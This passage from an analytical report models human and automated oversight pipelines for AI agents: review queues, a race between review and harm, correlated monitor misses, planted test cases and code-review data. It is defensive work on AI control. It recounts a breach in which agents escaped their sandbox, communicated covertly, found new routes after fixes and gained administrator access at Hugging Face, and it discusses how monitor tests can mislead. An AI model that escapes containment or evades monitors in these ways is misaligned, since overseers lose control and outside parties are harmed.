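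Lykouris and Weng show how a whole type of post can go unreviewed. In their example, text posts are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful. The algorithm has to learn how harmful videos are, so it uses an optimistic estimate of the benefit of reviewing them, a standard way to encourage exploration. But videos have much shorter lifetimes and arrive only after a long queue of text posts has formed. Reviewers always take posts from the longer queue, so they almost certainly never see a video. With no labels, the algorithm estimates the average harm of videos as zero and leaves them all up.

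In a simulation of 100,000 periods, roughly 38,000 videos arrived and this version of the algorithm reviewed none of them. The optimism failed because it applied only to the benefit of reviewing the current post. The algorithm did not account for the information a label would provide about later posts.

The remedy is a separate queue that holds one post at a time. If the algorithm can't tell whether a type of post is harmful on average, and the separate queue is empty, it puts the next post of that type there. Reviewers take that post before any other. The number of posts that need this treatment grows only with the logarithm of the running time, so they take up little of the reviewers' capacity. In the simulation, the algorithm with this queue learned early that most videos were harmful.

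The separate queue helps only with types for which the algorithm's estimated uncertainty is high. It also assumes that costs within a type don't change over time. A new version of an agent could make a previously safe type of action dangerous, but the estimated uncertainty for that type would stay low because it is based on old labels. A random sample of unflagged actions can reveal such a change, though finding a rare harm this way takes many more reviews.

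### When the monitor becomes less reliable

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a monitor whose reliability changes. The system alternates at random between a normal state and one or more states of *drift*, in which the same risk score means a higher expected cost of error. The controller knows the current state, θ, and the number of cases at the human stage, q. It escalates a case with risk score s if

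c_auto(s, θ) ≥ c_h + ΔV(q, θ)

The left side is the expected cost of leaving the decision to the AI. On the right, c_h is the direct cost of a review and ΔV is the long-run cost of having one more case in the queue. Economists would call ΔV the shadow price of the reviewers' time.

As the queue grows, ΔV rises, which raises the score a case needs for escalation. Drift increases the loss from AI decisions, which favours escalation, but it also means more cases will soon need review, which favours saving the reviewers' time. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls during drift if the first effect is always at least as large as the second. An operator can't easily check this condition in advance, because ΔV is itself part of the solution.

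They also derive a limit that applies to every threshold. Suppose safety requires people to review at least a certain share of cases in each state. If the average required workload, weighted by the time spent in each state, exceeds the reviewers' capacity, then either the queue grows without limit or some of those cases go without review. In the example pipeline, suppose reviewers must see 1% of actions in normal times and 2.5% during drift, which occurs 20% of the time. The average is 1.3%, or 1,300 cases a day, which exceeds the team's capacity even though it has room for more cases on most days.

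In a simulation, ten tasks arrived per minute and five reviewers could each finish 1.2 per minute. Wang and Rachev compared three rules.

| Rule | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Reacts to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Reacts to the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The 55% saving over the fixed threshold is not good evidence for reacting to the queue. Wang and Rachev criticize the fixed rule partly for building up massive queues, but its queue averaged only 0.22 cases. If that figure includes cases under review, as q does in the model, the five reviewers were busy about 4% of the time. The threshold was too high. With the stated costs and the Erlang C formula, a fixed threshold of 0.31 would escalate about 40% of tasks and cost about 24 per minute, which is less than the supposedly optimal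 rule. An optimal rule can't cost more than a fixed one, so the reported figures probably contain an error.

A fixed threshold can do well here because the average arrival rate and the number of reviewers never change. Lykouris and Weng's simulation is a better test of reacting to the queue because its staffing varies.

If the figures for the other two rules are roughly right, tracking drift lowers the total cost by only about 4% but nearly halves severe errors. The model assumes that the controller notices drift at once and that reviewers never tire or make mistakes. In practice, the gain would depend on how quickly the operator notices drift. Reviewers' labels are one way to detect it, but a long queue delays them.

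### A hard cap on review time

A simpler approach is to fix the amount of review and adjust everything else to fit. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) does this with a classifier that gives a set of possible answers for each case. Within each class, the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. A person reviews the case unless the set contains exactly one answer. When referrals exceed the review budget, the system raises α, which shrinks the sets so that more of them contain a single answer.

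Raising α weakens the guarantee by a known amount. An increase from 5% to 8%, for example, lowers it from 95% to 92%. Raising α reduces the number of cases sent to people only up to a point, because a high enough α produces empty sets, which also go to a person.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) proposes a hard cap on reviewers' hours in each period for institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Each institution would set its cap below the workload at which its own records show errors starting to rise, which should also help with the reviewer fatigue described earlier. Unfinished work carries over to the next period. Submissions that are unusually long or complex, or that exceed a person's allowance, must go through an extra step that requires a verified person to wait.

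Naito proves that the cap limits the reviewers' workload but not the backlog, so the institution must also restrict what it admits. If demand grows by a constant percentage each year and the cap stays the same, the share of work admitted has to shrink towards zero.

If the example team starts with 1,000 cases a day and the caseload grows 30% a year, it reaches its capacity of 1,200 in about eight months. After five years it could review only 32% of cases. Doubling the number of reviewers would postpone the overload by 2.6 years, whatever the team's initial size. Slower growth helps more than a one-off increase in capacity, which is Naito's main argument for limiting submissions.

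Under assumed ranges for growth and other parameters, Naito's design postpones overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. In most simulated cases, the advantage disappears if submitters learn to get around the design within about six years. Naito describes the design as a way to gain time.

The proposal is for places where anyone can submit work. A company that runs its own agents can limit their number directly, so it doesn't need to discourage submissions. Making a person wait would also do little to slow agents that work unattended. The result about the cap still applies, because it depends only on how much work arrives and how much the reviewers do.

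### What happens to the other 100 cases

None of these rules gives the reviewers in the example pipeline more time. At an escalation rate of 1.3%, the operator still has to decline, delay or block 100 cases a day.

Declining a case means letting the action stand without review. Suppose 2% of the 1,300 cases are harmful. Declining 100 at random would let through two harmful actions a day. If the monitor's scores are informative, only 0.5% of the 100 lowest-scoring cases might be harmful, so declining those would let through one harmful action every two days. Declining cases keeps the queue short, but the pipeline then misses harm that reviewers would otherwise have reached late. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how fast the harm grows while a case waits.

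The operator can delay the cases and still promise that someone will read them, but each day's new cases will wait two hours longer than the previous day's. Putting the 100 least urgent cases in a low-priority pile keeps the main queue short, but if the team never has time for that pile, the operator has declined those cases without saying so.

Blocking by default stops the harm but also stops useful work. If 0.5% of the 100 cases are harmful, nearly all the blocked actions are harmless, although the blocked actions are only about 0.1% of the agents' 100,000 daily actions. Some agents will try again another way, which adds cases. The example pipeline checks actions after agents take them, so blocking would mean either holding flagged actions until a decision, or pausing the agent and undoing what it did, which isn't always possible.

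To choose between declining and blocking, the operator can use the second step of Lykouris and Weng's algorithm, which picks the default with the lower expected loss. If allowing a harmful action is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking is better when the chance of harm is above about 1%. In this example, the operator should allow the lowest-scoring cases, which have a 0.5% chance of harm, but block cases chosen at random, which have a 2% chance.

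Oversight still suffers if the operator makes no choice. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, congestion leads reviewers to pass more drafts unchecked, so some of the 1,300 cases would be marked as reviewed without being checked. Naito makes a similar argument for explicit limits, since people can audit and contest a stated rule but may not notice a gradual loss of care.

Under an explicit rule, a short queue no longer shows that the team has enough capacity, so the operator has to count the cases the rule declines and check some of them. Reading five a day, chosen at random, would take half an hour of the team's 120 hours and push five other cases out of review. If 2% of declined cases were harmful, the 150 checked in a month would include about three harmful ones.

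## Missed harm and the race between review and damage

A harmful action gets past a pipeline if a check fails to flag it or if the checks flag it too late. The total time for a case is the sum of the times it spends at successive stages, so if a monitor takes half an hour and a reviewer takes two hours, the case takes two and a half hours. The pipeline's recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, is the product of the recalls of its stages. If the monitor flags 80% of harmful cases and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, together they catch 80% × 90% = 72%.

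Long chains therefore miss many harmful cases even when every stage is good. OpenAI's four automated layers and its human responders make up five stages. In a strict series, five stages with a recall of 90% each would catch only 59% of harmful cases. To catch 90%, each stage would need a recall of about 98%.

### Checks in series and in parallel

Checks are in series when each one has to flag a case for the pipeline to stop it. They are in parallel when they all see the case and any one flag is enough. If parallel checks are independent, their miss rates multiply. For example, if one check misses 20% of harmful cases and another misses 10%, both would miss only 2%, so together they would catch 98%.

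The drawback of parallel checks is that their false alarms add up. Suppose the operator of the example pipeline adds a second monitor that also escalates 1% of actions. If the two monitors rarely raise the same false alarm, the reviewers receive nearly 2,000 cases a day but can finish only 1,200. To stay within that limit, the operator would have to reduce each monitor's escalation rate to about 0.6%, which would lower each monitor's recall.

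How much two checks stop depends heavily on how they are combined. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command, and an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Together, the two would stop at most 13.6% of the commands if both had to object, and at least 89% if either objection were enough, however much their mistakes overlap.

### The race formula

A pipeline can also lose a case by reaching it too late. In chemistry, if an intermediate can turn into either the desired product with rate constant k or a useless by-product with rate constant h, the two reactions compete, and the share that becomes product is k/(k + h). Review and harm compete in the same way for each harmful case in a pipeline that checks actions afterwards.

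Let harm occur at rate h, and let stage i finish a case at rate kᵢ and have recall rᵢ. The chance of catching the case in time follows in three steps:

1. In a very short time dt, the first stage finishes with probability k₁dt and the harm occurs with probability h dt. The stage therefore finishes first with probability k₁/(k₁ + h).
2. If it does, it flags the case with probability r₁.
3. The harm is no more likely to occur in the next hour than it was at the start, so the second stage begins a new race on the same terms.

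The result is a product with one factor for each stage:

P = r₁ × k₁/(k₁ + h) × r₂ × k₂/(k₂ + h) × …

This derivation assumes that the times are exponentially distributed and independent of each other and of whether a stage recognises the case. The recalls can be multiplied because each stage's recall is calculated over only the harmful cases that reach it.

Take a monitor that finishes 2 cases per hour of waiting and work (half an hour per case) with a recall of 0.8, and a human stage with a rate of 0.5 per hour (two hours per case) and a recall of 0.9. If h is 0.1 per hour, harm takes ten hours on average, and

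P = 0.8 × 2/2.1 × 0.9 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.57

If review were instantaneous, this would rise to 0.72, the product of the recalls. The table compares halving one stage's time with halving its misses.

| Change | Chance of catching the case in time |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Monitor twice as fast | 59% |
| Human recall up from 90% to 95% | 60% |
| Human stage twice as fast | 62% |
| Monitor recall up from 80% to 90% | 64% |

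The human stage causes 80% of the delay, so an operator following the slowest-step rule would choose to improve it. But the monitor's misses cause more harm than the delay does. The operator should still compare how much effort each improvement would take before choosing, because halving the monitor's misses may be much harder than doubling the speed of review.

Control coefficients also apply to P. Raising any stage's recall by one percent raises P by one percent, while raising its speed by one percent raises P by h/(k + h) percent, which is 0.17 percent for the human stage and 0.05 percent for the monitor. Stage speeds affect P only relative to the speed of the harm, so if agents did damage twice as fast and nothing else changed, P would fall from 57% to 47%.

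The best improvement therefore depends on how quickly harm follows the action.

| Average time until harm | No change | Human stage twice as fast | Monitor recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 70% | 71% | 79% |
| 10 hours | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| 1 hour | 16% | 24% | 18% |

The two improvements are equally good when harm takes seven hours on average. Below that, faster review catches more.

### Waiting counts in the race

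The rate k has to account for the time a case spends waiting, so it is very sensitive to the number of alarms. For a single reviewer with random arrivals and exponential service times, a case's total time at the stage is also exponential, with a rate equal to the service rate minus the arrival rate. A reviewer who can finish 10 cases an hour and receives 9.5 therefore has a k of 0.5 per hour, as in the example.

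Suppose this reviewer works behind the monitor, and the operator raises the monitor's recall to 90% by making it more sensitive. The gain disappears if cases spend 3.5 hours at the human stage instead of two, which happens when arrivals rise by only 2.3%, from 9.5 to about 9.7 an hour. Cutting arrivals to 9 an hour, by contrast, would double k.

Shift patterns matter even more. In the example pipeline, with harm at 0.1 per hour, reviewers who all work the same six hours would reach a decision before the harm in about 49% of harmful cases they receive. If the same 20 people staggered their shifts, the figure would be about 98%. No improvement in the reviewers' recall could match that. (The race formula, with the single shift's average time of 8.6 hours, gives 54% instead of 49%, because overnight waits aren't exponential.)

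### Harm that doesn't arrive at random

The assumption of exponential times is less reliable for harm than for reviews. Some harm is immediate, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, and a later check can't prevent it. Other harm needs many preparatory steps. If the harm always occurred exactly ten hours after the action, the monitor and reviewer in the example would finish in time in 99% of cases, and P would be 71% instead of 57%.

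Harm can also build up gradually until somebody stops it. Suppose an agent leaks data at a steady rate. The leak lasts 2.5 hours on average if the pipeline catches it, but 30 days if the pipeline misses it and someone has to notice by other means. With a combined recall of 72%, the average leak lasts 203 hours, and misses account for 99% of that. Doubling the speed of human review shortens the average by less than an hour, while raising the monitor's recall to 90% shortens it by 64 hours.

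### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents included both slow preparation and fast damage. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, reconstructs the dates from a talk by OpenAI:

- **May 26:** Agents gained indirect access to the internet by attacking an internal server that stores software packages.
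- **July 4:** The agents' activity overloaded that server. OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials, deleted the messages that agents had left for each other, and fixed the flaw they had used.
- **July 8:** Agents found another way to communicate, and the attacks that led to the breach began.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous agents had attacked it.
- **July 20:** OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

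Those attacks began six weeks after the first escape. If the average time to harm had been six weeks, a review that took two and a half hours would almost certainly have been fast enough. The failure to respond was a bigger problem than the speed of review. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw models escape their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) in late May and let the evaluation run. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In the race formula, a stage that receives an alarm and does nothing has a recall of zero, so P is zero however good the monitors are.

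OpenAI responded on July 4, but the agents found a new route within four days. A case therefore counts as caught only if the response removes the danger as well as the particular flaw.

Once the agents were inside Hugging Face, there was much less time for review. According to Willison's timeline, they went from controlling a single component to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. If harm took 13 hours on average, the monitor and reviewer in the example would finish before it occurred 83% of the time, assuming no missed cases. OpenAI took four days after the public disclosure to connect the attack with its own agents.

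According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its production safeguards would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. But OpenAI had turned some safeguards off for these evaluations to measure what the models could do. A monitor can only catch harm where it is running, so the formula needs another factor for coverage. A monitor with a recall of 80% that covers 90% of an organisation's agents catches 72% of the harmful cases. monika_j and Hobbhahn list six claims that a developer should be able to support about its monitoring, and they put coverage first, ahead of the claim that the monitors would detect a rogue agent.

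### Denying by default

An operator can keep flagged actions from causing damage before review by holding them until a person decides, but then needs a rule for when no reviewer is free. Besanson's rule in SARC is to deny an action if no one can decide on it within its *reversibility window*, the time during which someone could still undo the action without growing costs. Every rule that escalates an action must state its window. Besanson calls escalation without a time limit "deferred autonomy" and argues that allowing actions by default would remove oversight when reviewers are busiest.

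SARC treats a timeout more severely than a refusal. If a person refuses an action, the agent makes a new plan, but if time runs out, the run ends, so the agent can't add to the queue by trying again. A person can also change the action, but the new version must pass the automatic checks before it goes ahead.

The choice of default makes a large difference when reviewers are slow. Suppose the example pipeline held its 1,000 flagged actions a day for review, with five reviewers always on duty and Besanson's ten-minute limit. On average, a case would wait 4.5 minutes and its review would take another six. Under the Erlang C formula's assumptions, about 41% of cases would have no decision after ten minutes if reviewers also finished expired cases.

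With a monitor recall of 80% and a human recall of 90%, allowing the undecided actions would stop 42% of harmful actions. Denying them would stop 75%, slightly more than the 72% that reviewers with unlimited time would stop, because a timeout also blocks some harmful actions that a reviewer would have wrongly approved. But the pipeline would also refuse about 410 actions a day that no one had finished reviewing, and most of them would be harmless. Slow review would then reduce the operator's useful work instead of safety. The operator would notice this more easily and have a reason to hire more reviewers.

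The rule protects only against flagged actions. Besanson's purchase-order example has an exact trigger, an amount of €50,000 or more, so it never misses an order of that size. But an agent could avoid it by splitting a €90,000 purchase into two orders of €45,000. For harm that requires judgement to recognise, the monitor's recall limits how much the rule can stop. In Besanson's simulated purchasing task, SARC allowed no violations of its strict rules when the triggers were exact, but violations rose with the error rate when Besanson added errors to the checks.

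The window can also be hard to estimate. A company can cancel most purchase orders for a while, but an agent can't take back a password it has published. The window for such an action closes as soon as it happens, so the operator has to hold the action for review beforehand or forbid it.

### How uncertain is a monitor's recall?

Because every point of recall matters, the operator needs to measure it. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only those somebody noticed, so a monitor may do better on them than on incidents nobody has found. Simulated attacks can cover more kinds of harm, but the results depend on who or what writes the attacks.

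AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) measured how large that dependence can be. Developers have no records of real attacks before deployment, so they often test monitors on synthetic attacks, which are invented records of an agent causing harm. AISI's Red Team varied the method of generating these attacks, which it calls the attack policy, and found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the policy. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks represent the harm that would occur in real use.

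In the race example, a monitor with those miss rates would put P anywhere from 55% to 71%. That range is about three times as wide as the gain from doubling the speed of human review. An operator who has tested the monitor against only one attack policy can't be confident about which stage to improve.

### When checks make the same mistakes

The same result makes it risky to multiply the miss rates of parallel checks. Suppose 5% of attacks are of a hard kind that a monitor misses 23% of the time, and it misses 0.2% of the rest. Its average miss rate is 1.3%. If a second monitor has the same average and its misses are independent, both miss about 1 attack in 5,500. But if the second monitor has trouble with the same attacks, both miss about 1 in 380, or 15 times as many, and nearly all of these are hard attacks. These proportions are invented, and AISI tested one monitor rather than a pair,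 but multiplying will underestimate joint misses whenever the same attacks are much harder than the rest for both monitors.

In a series, overlapping mistakes do less damage and can even help, because two checks that miss the same cases lose fewer in total than two that miss different ones. The table shows the range for checks with recalls of 80% and 90%, both measured on all harmful cases.

| | Misses never overlap | Misses are independent | Misses overlap as much as possible |
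|---|---|---|---|
| Both must flag (series) | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Either can flag (parallel) | 100% | 98% | 90% |

Overlap mainly weakens designs that rely on one check to catch what another misses. OpenAI's technical report on the breach similarly concludes that security controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be independent of one another. Such independence may be difficult to achieve with AI monitors. Developers often build them from their own internal models, as monika_j and Hobbhahn point out, and related models could share blind spots with each other and with the agents they watch.

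Overlap also makes the operator underestimate how many cases both checks missed. A common way to estimate the total number of cases, including the missed ones, is to multiply the numbers each check found and divide by the number both found. If there are 100 harmful cases and two independent monitors find 80 each, they should have 64 in common, and 80 × 80/64 gives the correct total of 100. If they have 75 in common, the estimate is only about 85. The monitors have found 85 different cases between them, so the operator would conclude that they had missed almost none, when they had missed 15.

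If human reviewers defer to the monitor, their errors can overlap with its errors. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of flagged harmful cases when they judge for themselves, but the monitor labels a quarter of these cases as minor. If reviewers trust the label and recognise only half of that quarter, their recall falls to 80%. With a monitor recall of 80%, the pipeline then catches 64% of harmful cases instead of 72%, before counting any losses from delay.

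Deference does more damage when reviewers read a random sample of cases the monitor didn't flag, because the sample is meant to find the monitor's mistakes. Three harmful cases found in a 5% sample would normally suggest about 60 misses in total, but if reviewers overlooked half the harmful cases in the sample because they knew the monitor had cleared them, the total is about 120. The operator can reduce this bias by mixing sampled cases with flagged ones and hiding the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement. Each case may then take longer because reviewers start without the monitor's explanation, and the operator has to include that extra time in k.

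## How to find the bottleneck in a running pipeline

To use the capacity rule and the race formula, an operator has to get service times, waits and recalls from the pipeline. The procedure below combines methods from computing, factory planning and chemistry.

1. Choose the result that matters: how many actions the pipeline can handle, how long a case takes, or how much harm the pipeline catches in time.
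2. At each stage, log arrivals, completions, the time spent working on each case, and the age of the cases still waiting.
3. Calculate each stage's utilization and its demand per action.
4. Check whether the backlogs are level or growing before using any steady-state formula.
5. Change one stage slightly and measure the effect on the chosen result.

The first step is to choose which result to improve, because the choice can change which step is the bottleneck. Glasserman and Wang (1999), in *Fill-Rate Bottlenecks in Production-Inventory Networks*, simulated a factory that delivered 93.0% of orders on time. Lowering utilization at the busiest station from 90% to 85% raised on-time delivery to 93.8%, while lowering it at the least busy station from 60% to 55% raised on-time delivery to 95.2%. Processing times varied widely at the least busy station but were constant at the busiest.

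### What to log

Denning and Buzen's *The Operational Analysis of Queueing Network Models* (1978) analyzes computer systems using a few measurements. Over a period T, a stage receives A cases, completes C and is busy for a time B. Its average service time per case is B/C, and its utilization is B/T. For a stage with several workers, B is their total working time, and utilization is B divided by their total time on duty.

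These counts also reveal errors in the log. If the example pipeline's reviewers complete 1,000 six-minute cases a day, they should be busy for 100 hours. If they are busy for 110, the log is missing ten hours of work, perhaps second reviews.

The log should continue until someone has removed the danger. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to fix. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A log that stopped when the person opened the case would have shown a delay of at most 18 minutes.

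The age of waiting cases matters because an average over completed cases leaves out those nobody has reached. If reviewers never get to the low-priority cases, those cases don't affect the average wait, however old they get.

### Is the backlog level?

Denning and Buzen's test is whether (A − C)/C is close to zero, where A is the number of arrivals in the measurement period and C is the number of completions. At a 1.3% escalation rate, the example team receives 1,300 cases a day and completes 1,200, so the ratio is 8% whether the operator measures it over a day or a month. If the backlog only fluctuates, the ratio shrinks as the period gets longer. For example, 20 leftover cases are 2% of a day's 1,000 completions but less than 0.1% of a month's. Where people work a single shift, the period should cover whole days, because a backlog that forms every night isn't a sign of overload.

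A growing backlog at one stage also keeps later stages less busy than they would otherwise be. If overloaded monitors process only half of all actions, reviewers who are busy 50% of the time will be busy all the time once the monitors can process every action.

### Changing one stage

Kuo, Lim and Meerkov (1996), in *Bottlenecks in serial production lines*, define a factory's bottleneck as the machine whose speed has the largest effect on the line's performance, much as IUPAC defines the rate-controlling step. They acknowledge that engineers can't measure these effects on a running line, so they propose comparing how often each machine stops because it has no parts to work on or nowhere to put finished ones.

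An oversight operator can run experiments, but random variation hides small effects. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted cases and a change raises that to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would need about 1,500 planted cases before the change and 1,500 after. Detecting an improvement to 85% would take only about 50 before and 50 after. Most operators will therefore have to make much larger changes than the one percent change used to define a control coefficient.

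Finding the stage that limits throughput requires a different test, because speeding up a stage doesn't raise output while every stage is keeping up. The operator can replay recorded actions at increasing speed through a copy of the automated stages and see where a backlog first starts to grow. For the human stage, the operator can calculate the maximum throughput from the log.

The other results are also worth measuring after each change. In one of Denning and Buzen's examples, a computer centre considers a processor five times as fast to run more batch jobs. The extra jobs would compete with interactive users for the same disk, raising those users' response time from 4 seconds to at least 7.8.

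### A diagnosis from an invented log

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day. Forty monitor instances check every action and pass 1% to 50 AI investigators, which pass 30% of those to human reviewers. Two reviewers are on duty at all times, and all checks happen after the action. The log covers one week. Over the previous month, the operator planted 200 harmful cases at each stage.

| | Monitors | Investigators | Reviewers |
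|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 700,000 | 7,000 | 2,100 |
| Completions | 700,003 | 6,996 | 2,100 |
| Total working time | 5,833 hours | 4,664 hours | 70 hours |
| Service time | 30 seconds | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Average wait | 2 seconds | none | 5 seconds |
| Utilization | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Demand per action | 0.75 seconds | 0.48 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| Planted cases caught | 170 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 120 of 200 |

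Arrivals and completions nearly match at every stage, so the backlogs are steady. The monitors have the largest demand, which caps the pipeline at 115,200 actions a day. Investigation takes 40 of the 43 minutes a case needs to pass through all three stages. Only faster investigations would shorten those 40 minutes, because no case waits for an investigator and adding more of them would have no effect.

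The reviewers miss the most harm. They caught 60% (±7 percentage points) of the planted cases, clearly worse than the other two stages. If harm takes ten hours on average to occur, the race formula gives a 43% chance of catching a harmful action in time. Even a perfect monitor would raise that only to 50%.

Suppose the operator tries three changes, one at a time. In the third, reviewers spend six minutes on each case instead of two and catch 85% of planted cases.

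| Change | Most actions per day | Average time per case | Harm caught in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115,200 | 43 minutes | 43% |
| 10% more monitors | 126,720 | 43 minutes | 43% |
| Investigators twice as fast | 115,200 | 23 minutes | 44% |
| Reviewers take six minutes | 115,200 | 50 minutes | 60% |

Each change improves one result and does little or nothing for the other two. The most effective change for safety makes the pipeline slower.

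Improving one stage can also move the throughput bottleneck to another. With six-minute reviews, the reviewers can support 160,000 actions a day, so they would become the bottleneck if the operator raised the number of monitors to 56 or more.

### What a short queue can hide

Without the planted cases, the reviewers in this log would have looked like the healthiest stage, because cases waited five seconds and the reviewers were busy only a fifth of the time. A short queue can mean that reviewers have spare capacity, that they are careless, or that the monitor escalates too few cases.

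*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, recommends that organisations track six measures of human review. The table lists each measure and what else could explain a reassuring value.

| Measure | Reassuring value | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Age of waiting cases | Low | Careless review, or a monitor that escalates too little |
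| Approvals per hour | High | Reviewers approve without reading |
| Time per review | Long | Confusing cases, tired reviewers, or a case left open over lunch |
| Escalation rate | Low | The monitor misses harm |
| Override rate (how often reviewers reverse an automated decision) | Low | Reviewers defer to the monitor |
| Planted errors caught | High | The planted errors are too easy or look artificial |

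An operator can distinguish between the three explanations for a short queue by planting some cases at the start of the pipeline, as if an agent had taken the action, and others directly in the reviewers' queue.

- If the monitor flags most of the first group and reviewers catch most of the second, the team has spare capacity.
- If the monitor flags most of the first group but reviewers miss many of the second, the problem is in the review.
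- If the monitor misses many of the first group but reviewers catch most of the second, the monitor escalates too little.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both monitors and people. This measures the whole pipeline well, but it can't show which stage is weak. A monitor that catches 90% followed by reviewers who catch 60% gives the same total catch rate, 54%, as a monitor that catches 60% followed by reviewers who catch 90%. Chemists likewise can't tell which step is slow if they measure only the final product of A → B → C.

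*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests testing reviewers on both invented cases and real past ones, including near misses, after someone has worked out the right answers to the real cases without time pressure. If reviewers miss as many cases with a light workload as with their normal one, hiring more people is unlikely to help.

Other fields already run such tests. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. They had found no comparable published test of the people who review AI monitors' flags. (Anthropic's test with dangerous commands involved people approving an agent's requests, which is a different job.)

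Planted cases probably make oversight look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar experiment, in which an AI system has instructions to sabotage research, and cautions that a controlled test doesn't quite measure the oversight achieved in real work. It recommends reporting detection rates by type of task as well as overall, which would help identify types of task with low detection rates despite a good average.

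### Did code review become the limit?

Software teams are a useful real example because AI now writes much of their code, and people have traditionally reviewed each change before it joins the main codebase. Developers submit a change as a *pull request*, which records when it arrived, who reviewed it and when it was merged.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

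| | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Review became slower for changes that people examined closely. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The threshold for all pull requests peaked at about 66 hours and then fell, because more changes skipped close human review.

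Human review did not cap the company's output. The number of pull requests tripled, and the share that merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by bypassing human review, not by reviewing faster.

Close review might have become the limit if the company had kept its old standard. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Based on the table, the total number of pull requests with a written comment rose by about two-thirds, but it would have had to triple to keep their share at 39%. However, reviewers may have written fewer comments because AI reviewers had already found the obvious problems, so the data don't show how much close review people could have done.

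Defects are harder to assess. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that these measures miss some defects and incidents. An undiscovered flaw, for example, doesn't lead to a fix. Planted bugs would have shown whether AI and human review together caught as much as before.

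The company could also have tested whether close review was the bottleneck by keeping the old share of written reviews in a few randomly chosen projects and logging whether their backlogs kept growing.

Figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking developers' work, also show that review can slow down without limiting the number of merges. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites the company's 2025 finding that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, although review took 91% longer and bug counts were 9% higher. The paper presents this as a bottleneck that stops faster coding from raising throughput, which is hard to reconcile with nearly twice as many merges. The argument is stronger if throughput means completed tasks, which rose by only 21%.

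In public GitHub projects, by contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month from about May 2025, but were less likely to receive a review. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that pull requests from OpenAI's Codex agent closed about ten times as fast as people's, and questions how deeply anyone had reviewed them. Part of the difference in speed could also be because the agents' changes were simpler.

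Whether a person reviews a pull request may depend more on how many the contributor submits than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of the AI-written ones. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. People reviewed less than 30% of the pull requests from contributors who submitted exceptionally many, with or without AI.
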